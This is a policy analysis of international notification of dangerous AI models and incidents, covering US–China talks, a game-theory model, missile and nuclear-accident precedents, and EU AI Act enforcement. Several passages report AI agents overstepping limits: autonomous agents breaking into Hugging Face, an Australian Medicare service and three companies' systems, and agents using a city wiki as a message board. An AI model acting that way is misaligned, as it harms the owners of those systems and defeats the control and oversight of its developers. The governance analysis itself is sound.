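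Each side has also suspected that safety warnings are a trick. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China in the AI race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Both governments have since softened their tone, but a sincere notice about a dangerous model could still look like an attempt to slow the recipient down.

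### A two-state model of the choice

Suppose a state gains 3 points from receiving its rival's notice of a planned model, because it can prepare, and loses 2 points from sending its own. These numbers are invented, and the basic result depends only on the gain being larger than the loss.

| | China notifies | China stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States notifies** | US 1, China 1 | US −2, China 3 |
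| **The United States stays silent** | US 3, China −2 | US 0, China 0 |

Whatever China does, the United States is 2 points better off staying silent than notifying, and the same is true for China. Both therefore stay silent and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had notified. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose each state keeps notifying until the other fails to, and then stops for good. Let *p* be the chance, after each exchange, that there will be another one. A state that always notifies expects 1 + p + p² + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − p) points, while a state that stays silent gets 3 points once and nothing afterwards. Notifying is the better choice if:

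1 ÷ (1 − p) ≥ 3, so p ≥ 2/3

This assumes that a state always finds out when its rival fails to notify it. If it finds out only half the time, a state that never notifies expects 3 ÷ (1 − p/2) points, and *p* has to be at least 4/5 for the exchange to hold. The ability to hide training runs therefore makes the exchange harder to sustain, even before any state is caught.

Narrowing the notice also helps. If it gives only the type of danger, the date of public release and a contact, the recipient might gain 2 points and the sender might lose only half a point. A state still does better by staying silent in a single exchange, but in a repeated one *p* only has to reach 1/4, or 2/5 if the rival discovers half the missing notices.

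Some messages are worth sending even to a rival that never replies. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, a quick call from Washington might have stopped Beijing from treating the intrusion as an American attack. If avoiding that mistake is worth 1 point to the United States and making the call takes away half a point, the United States does better by calling whatever China does, so it no longer faces a dilemma.

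The model is least reliable if one side expects the race to have a winner. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A government that believes this has little reason to protect future exchanges, because it expects the decisive one to come soon. The payoffs are also unlikely to be equal, since the leading state has more to give away.

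### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and discussed it again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that they would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping such models away from criminals and other non-state actors. This was a sensible place to start, because keeping models from terrorists harms neither government's interests. Lim and Kok report that the dialogue was not formalised in May. Chow reports that by July the two governments had agreed to a new round of talks but had announced few details.

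On 20 September, Bessent made a more specific proposal to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York: the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing wanted to reopen that issue most. Twelve days before the meeting, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China called the accusation groundless.

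Both governments published the result after Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council's text is almost the same but uses the term AI. The plan was evidently still unfinished, because a week later *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) described the emergency system as something Washington was going to propose.

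In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American and Chinese testers would compare methods, but he did not mention sharing the results for a particular model, assessing one together or announcing its release. This was more modest than some reports had suggested, which was that the talks would cover the assessment of models before deployment. It was also only an American expectation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list testing before release among the subjects.

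Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how that would work. AsiaOne's account includes nothing new on the incident channel. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

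The governments have agreed to a dialogue and a channel. They have not published a definition of an incident, named the offices that would send and receive warnings, or set a deadline for a warning or a reply. EconoTimes adds that nobody has said what either side should do after an alert.

The channel also does not provide for prior notice. An American company could train and release the most dangerous model yet without its government notifying China, as long as nothing went wrong. And because the channel has only two members, it does not notify other countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, and a message sent to China would not have reached Australia.

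### Deciding which incidents to report

A framework from 2026 offers one way to fill in the missing threshold. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, take an incident through eight questions:

1. Did AI help to cause it?
2. Is it the kind of incident the framework covers? Military use, for example, is outside it.
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, governments should hear at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.
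4. Should officials judge it alone or as part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. If the harm is below the threshold, do countries still need to work together to stop it spreading?
7. Is any of the harm irreversible, with consequences outside the country where it happened?
8. If nobody came to harm, was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

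The Medicare incident is a good test. OpenAI said the model got in during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and reported no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. If the company had lost control of the model, the third question would have required an immediate warning. Otherwise, the last question would probably still have led to an alert, because other companies' agents might do the same. A duty that began only at release would not have covered the incident, nor would California's definition, which requires death or injury.

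Gomez and Machado criticise rules that wait for confirmed harm. A company whose model weights are stolen will rarely see what the thief does with them, so by the time anyone confirms harm, it may be too late to act. They also warn that rules about single incidents miss harm that builds up across many incidents, such as large-scale manipulation. Their severity scale helps less with this kind of harm, because existing scales lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm. Some legal thresholds are also too hard to apply quickly. For example, an engineer who can report within an hour that a file has left the company's systems can't determine in that time whether an incident infringed European fundamental-rights law.

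Excluding military use makes sense for a general framework but would be a mistake in the US–China channel. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that one government could mistake a technical event for an attack because the two have no shared criteria for giving notice or responding. A call is most needed when the victim cannot tell whether a military was involved. The channel should therefore cover any intrusion that the other side might reasonably take for a military operation, even if the government giving notice is sure it was an accident.

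### Missile launches and nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a version of this problem in 1988, when they agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Two years earlier, after the Chernobyl disaster, states had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, but it requires notice only after an accident has happened.

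| | Missile-launch agreement, 1988 | Nuclear-accident convention, 1986 | US–China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What requires a message | Any planned launch of a long-range ballistic missile | An accident that could spread significant radioactivity to another state | An "incident", which neither side has defined |
| When | At least 24 hours before | "Forthwith" | No published deadline |
| What it contains | Planned date, launch area and impact area | Time, place and nature of the accident, then data that help others protect people | Not published |
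| Who handles it | Risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow | National contact points and the IAEA | Not announced |

The missile agreement worked for rivals because the country giving notice benefits from it. The other side might mistake a surprise test for the start of a nuclear war, and its leaders would have only minutes to decide how to respond. The notice also reveals little. American and Soviet satellites would have seen the launch anyway, and the message contains nothing about the missile's design. For a submarine launch, it gives only a broad area of ocean. The notices have continued even when relations were very bad. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending them.

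China has also agreed to give this kind of notice. It signed a launch-notification agreement with Russia in 2009. In September 2024, it told the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By then Moscow had lost much of its credibility, and its neighbours had lost two days in which they could have protected people and food. A state that expects others to detect an accident anyway gains little by hiding it. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted later that year, also made reporting voluntary for the most sensitive cases, accidents with nuclear weapons.

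A training run differs from both. It looks nothing like an attack, so notice of it calms fewer fears than notice of a missile launch, and it reveals more because a rival may not otherwise know about the run. AI incidents fall somewhere in between. The victim of an intrusion may find traces of it without learning whose model was responsible, so the government of a careless developer can still hope to avoid blame by staying silent. That government may not even know about the incident, because private companies run the models, whereas armed forces launch the missiles.

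The closest match to a missile test is the public release of a model, which the rival will see anyway. Announcing the release a few days early reveals only the date. But a missile notice only has to prevent panic, while notice of a model that is good at hacking helps only if the recipient has time to repair its networks, and 24 hours would be too short for that.

### From incident warnings to notice of deployments

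These precedents suggest starting with the messages that cost the sender least. No government has adopted the following sequence:

1. Make the incident channel work. Each side names an office that is open at all hours, sends regular test messages and must acknowledge every warning within a few hours. The three immediate triggers in Gomez and Machado's framework, plus intrusions that might look like attacks, would do as a first definition of an incident.
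2. Compare testing methods, as Bessent expects. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, also suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.
3. Give notice of a few public releases, limited to models above an agreed level of skill at hacking. China would announce the strongest models whose weights its companies plan to publish, and the United States would announce its companies' strongest models before general release.
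4. Consider notice of internal deployment and training only if the earlier steps have worked for some years.

The third step is a plausible trade because each side would get notice of the releases that worry it. American officials want warning of Chinese model weights that can't be withdrawn once released, while China has had reason to worry about the hacking abilities of American models since Mythos Preview. Earlier notice would be more useful, but a company might lose sales if a competitor learned its launch date a month ahead, so a week or two might be the most either side would accept at first.

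Sceptics can point to the poor record of crisis communication between the United States and China. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases the difficulty was that Chinese officials did not want to talk during a quarrel. Written messages would help, since an official can receive one without appearing to forgive the sender. The missile centres exchange standard written notices for much the same purpose.

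The sceptics' deeper objection is that better communication will not reduce the competition. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, thinks the channel would be easy to set up but doubts that the two governments will use it well. He expects companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage, and notes that the plan does not include the private sector. Events in November supported his doubts. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how much the two leaders still disagreed in public.

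Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has the best reply to the sceptics. Lim and Kok quote his view that the channel does not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to admit that they share vulnerabilities. That is convincing for incident warnings, which can protect the sender. It is much less convincing for notice of training, because the sender gives up information and gets nothing unless the rival does the same. The sceptics are probably right that the United States and China will not announce training runs to each other soon. They may or may not give notice of selected releases, depending on whether either side has by then used the incident channel to report bad news honestly.

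Officials could judge that by comparing the warnings they received with the incidents that later came out through journalists, victims or the companies themselves. If an American model broke into a Chinese network and Beijing learned of it from a newspaper, China would have little reason to go further.

A serious AI accident might lead states to agree sooner. States adopted the nuclear-accident convention only five months after Chernobyl, partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985, which gave negotiators a text to work from. American and Chinese officials could similarly draft an agreement on notice of AI releases, even if neither government is ready to sign it.

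## Using market-access rules instead of a notification treaty

Even if American and Chinese officials draft a good agreement on notice of AI releases, their governments may never sign it. Without waiting for them, another state or bloc can require every company that sells AI there to report its models and assess their risks, wherever it trains them. The developer complies because it wants customers there, and it reports directly to the foreign regulator, so its home government doesn't have to send anything.

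Market-access rules partly avoid the prisoner's dilemma between rivals, because American and Chinese companies can both report to the EU without either government having to trust the other.

### What developers must tell the EU

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly, and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the main training run, so the notice can fall due before training starts.

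Suppose Example AI, the invented company from the model notice, plans to sell its model in Europe and decides on 1 February 2027 to train it with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would have to notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before training begins. This is closer to advance notice than anything in the American or Chinese rules now in force. But the company only has to show that the model meets the condition, not state the training dates, the expected abilities or the possible harm abroad. It may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

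Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay", in the words quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 supplies most of the detail. Companies that don't sign it, as Meta did not, have to show that they comply in some other way. For signatories, the timetable is roughly as follows:

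| When | What the Commission's AI Office receives |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of the company knowing that the model will cross the threshold | The notification |
| About four weeks after that, and before the model goes on sale | The company's framework for assessing and reducing risk |
| When the model goes on sale in the EU, or up to 15 working days later if the company sends an interim report | A Model Report, with the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead |
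| At least every six months, for the company's most capable models | An updated Model Report |
| Two to 15 days after the company learns of a serious incident, depending on the harm | A first incident report |

According to the law firm CMS's analysis *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a signatory may sell a model in the EU only after a full assessment finds the risk acceptable, a judgment the company makes itself. The company also runs lighter tests during development, at stages it chooses, but doesn't have to send the results to the AI Office as they come in. The Commission might therefore learn little more between Example AI's February notice and the model's launch.

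The framework must also explain who in the company is responsible for managing risk, so that an official should at least know whom to question. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance.

The incident rules are stricter than California's. A signatory must report the theft of model weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

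### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

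The Commission can now demand documents, test a model or have others test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

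The Commission has few staff to exercise these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and people who work with developers can report violations through a confidential channel, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

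The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. This is progress, since no treaty on AI notification has yet obtained any answers, but the companies' answers are not public.

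### What the Commission received about particular models

The EU AI Act's market-access rules worked poorly in an early case, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. The law firm CMS doubted that the Act covered a model nobody could buy in the EU, even if someone used it to break into European systems. CMS also thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. In May it was still unclear whether the AI Office had seen the model.

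By September the EU had better access to models. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman confirming that the cybersecurity agency ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and had earlier received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, so the access apparently did not result from a formal order. ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's chosen partners, but less than six weeks after the Commission's new powers began. The possibility of an order may have helped ENISA get access.

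The spokesman discussed access but did not say whether Anthropic or OpenAI had sent a notification or a Model Report for these models, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether the companies met their deadlines.

More is public about incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In another case, OpenAI's agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI publicly acknowledged this on 5 September and the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report two days later. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, although OpenAI's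 leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

In October the Commission said it had sent formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The AI Office could open formal cases in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

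### Certifying countries

The EU examines companies one at a time. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would examine countries instead:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws and regulators meet them, and certifies the countries that pass.
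3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.
4. A country that doesn't apply the trade restrictions can lose its own certificate.

Sanctions often fail because each state hopes that others will bear the cost. The last step would address this by putting a state's own trade at risk if it kept trading with an uncertified country. The idea is borrowed from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well countries oversee aviation safety. National regulators would deal with the developers, so an American company's secrets could stay in the United States.

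Kenya would not learn about a planned American model through certification alone. But the standards could include a duty to notify, and the penalty for breaking it would then be trade restrictions, which few notification systems have.

The import ban would be hard to apply, since a customs officer can't tell whether the engineers who designed a car used an uncertified model. The threat of a ban is also much less credible against the United States than against a small country, because banning American goods and software made with AI would badly hurt the importing countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states might start the scheme and admit others later. That could work if the group included the United States, but otherwise its members would struggle from the start to make the threat credible.

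### Access to chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. Under these rules, companies would first have to tell their own government about planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case, and eventually obtain approval.

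Chips are easier to control than goods made with AI. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Unlike the EU's rules, a condition on access to chips can affect a developer that never sells anything, because the developer still needs hardware.

But the condition would be least effective against the United States, where most frontier development takes place, because it controls much of this supply chain. American chip designers do depend on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch machines, but neither government seems very likely to cut off the United States over a missing notice. The condition would work best against countries that import chips, though the threat of losing imports has less force against China, which already faces American chip controls and is developing its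 own chips. A country that lost its certificate would also keep the chips it had, so Example AI could still repeat its 104-day run three times a year on its existing cluster.

Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on frontier training continuing to need huge amounts of compute, and that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it. The other obstacle is that building these institutions could take years or decades.

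### Giving a British law international reach

Britain has a smaller market than the EU and less control over chips than the United States. In December 2024 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published advice on how a planned British bill on frontier AI could still influence foreign developers. One route is a "London Effect", in which companies or governments elsewhere adopt British rules because they are clear and come early. Another is to offer free testing and safety certificates to developers of open-weight models, who are hard to regulate but might volunteer in return for these benefits.

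The group also suggested a clause covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. It could apply to a model that nobody sells there. The clause resembles the international rule on affected states, except that Britain would demand the information from the company instead of waiting for a notice from the state of origin. The group meant it as a backstop for emergencies. Enforcement would be difficult because a company with no staff, customers or assets in Britain could ignore a British fine.

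### What a treaty could still add

The EU already requires early notice from developers that plan to sell there, so a treaty would mainly add a fuller notice before training. The treaty would also cover developers that do not plan to sell in the EU.

The difference is larger for internal deployment. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide from the law firm Weil, says the Act generally leaves out models that a company uses only internally, unless they are essential to a product or service, or affect people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that such models are exempt, and notes that an internal research model played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face break-in. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives four arguments for covering internal use and tests them against the Act's exceptions, especially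 the one for scientific research.

The Commission's own position is narrower than some of these arguments. An official told Euronews that it would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting a model into service. Even if the Commission wins this argument, its rule would help only after an escape. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports another such escape, in which a Google Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test. A treaty could avoid the dispute by requiring notice before first internal use, as the model notice does.

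Companies can also avoid the Act by staying out of the EU market. Weil advises American developers that want to do this to exclude EU use in their contracts. A company may find this harder if it sells a safer version of the same model there. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so selling Fable in Europe probably brings the underlying model under the Act even if no European customer can buy Mythos. But a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe can train a model, however dangerous, without notifying the Commission, whereas a treaty would cover the laboratory because of where it operates.

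Published weights are harder to keep out of the EU. Freshfields lists public repositories among the ways a developer can put a model on the European market, so a Chinese company that uploads weights to one may have to notify the Commission. If the earlier estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Kimi K3 is right, Moonshot crossed the threshold. The Commission could fine such a company, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

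The Commission may also keep what it learns to itself. The Act lets it share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect that information, but does not require it to. The developer's risk assessment concerns harm in the EU, so it may not cover old industrial equipment in Kenya. A treaty could require a wider assessment and a warning to affected countries. In the meantime, the Commission could offer confidentiality agreements to countries outside the EU, which would take little effort.

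Small countries can't copy the EU's approach alone, because a company may leave a small market rather than comply. To use invented figures, suppose a developer makes $10 billion a year in profit, 20% of it in the EU and 0.1% in one small country. If a separate reporting duty costs the company $50 million a year, including delays and the risk of leaks, it will comply in the EU to protect $2 billion but leave the small country, where it makes only $10 million. If twenty such countries shared a single form, their markets would together be worth $200 million a year, and the company would have reason to stay. Trager and colleagues also propose giving states without frontier developers seats on the board of their planned international organisation, and letting it monitor companies for governments that lack the staff.

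### Overreach and retaliation

American companies and officials can object that the EU is regulating work done in California under laws that Californians had no vote on. The usual reply is that every country sets conditions for selling in its market. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, inspects foreign factories that make medicines for American patients. This reply is a good defence of requiring reports on models sold in Europe, but it is much weaker for a model that stays inside an American company, because the EU would have to justify the requirement by the model's possible harm instead of its sale. A narrow clause like the Oxford group's, limited to substantial and foreseeable harm, is easier to defend than a claim to supervise all foreign research.

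Retaliation is a more practical worry. If the Commission fined or restricted an American developer, the US government could respond with tariffs, which could hurt European exporters more than any report would help the Commission. The US government can also act on the companies directly, as it did in June when it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. The Commission responded that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to the headline of Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The Code lets companies remove material from a Model Report if national security law requires it, so a company's home government could use such a law to keep most of the report from the Commission.

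The EU can lower the risk of retaliation by applying the same duties to European and Chinese developers, asking only for information it can use, and reserving recalls for serious cases. Members of a treaty have less reason to retaliate because they have agreed to its demands.

Market rules could make a notification treaty more attractive. The EU could offer to accept a notice from the US government in place of separate reports from American companies, if the notice contained the same information and arrived just as early. The companies would have less paperwork, and the US government would regain some control over what information leaves the country.
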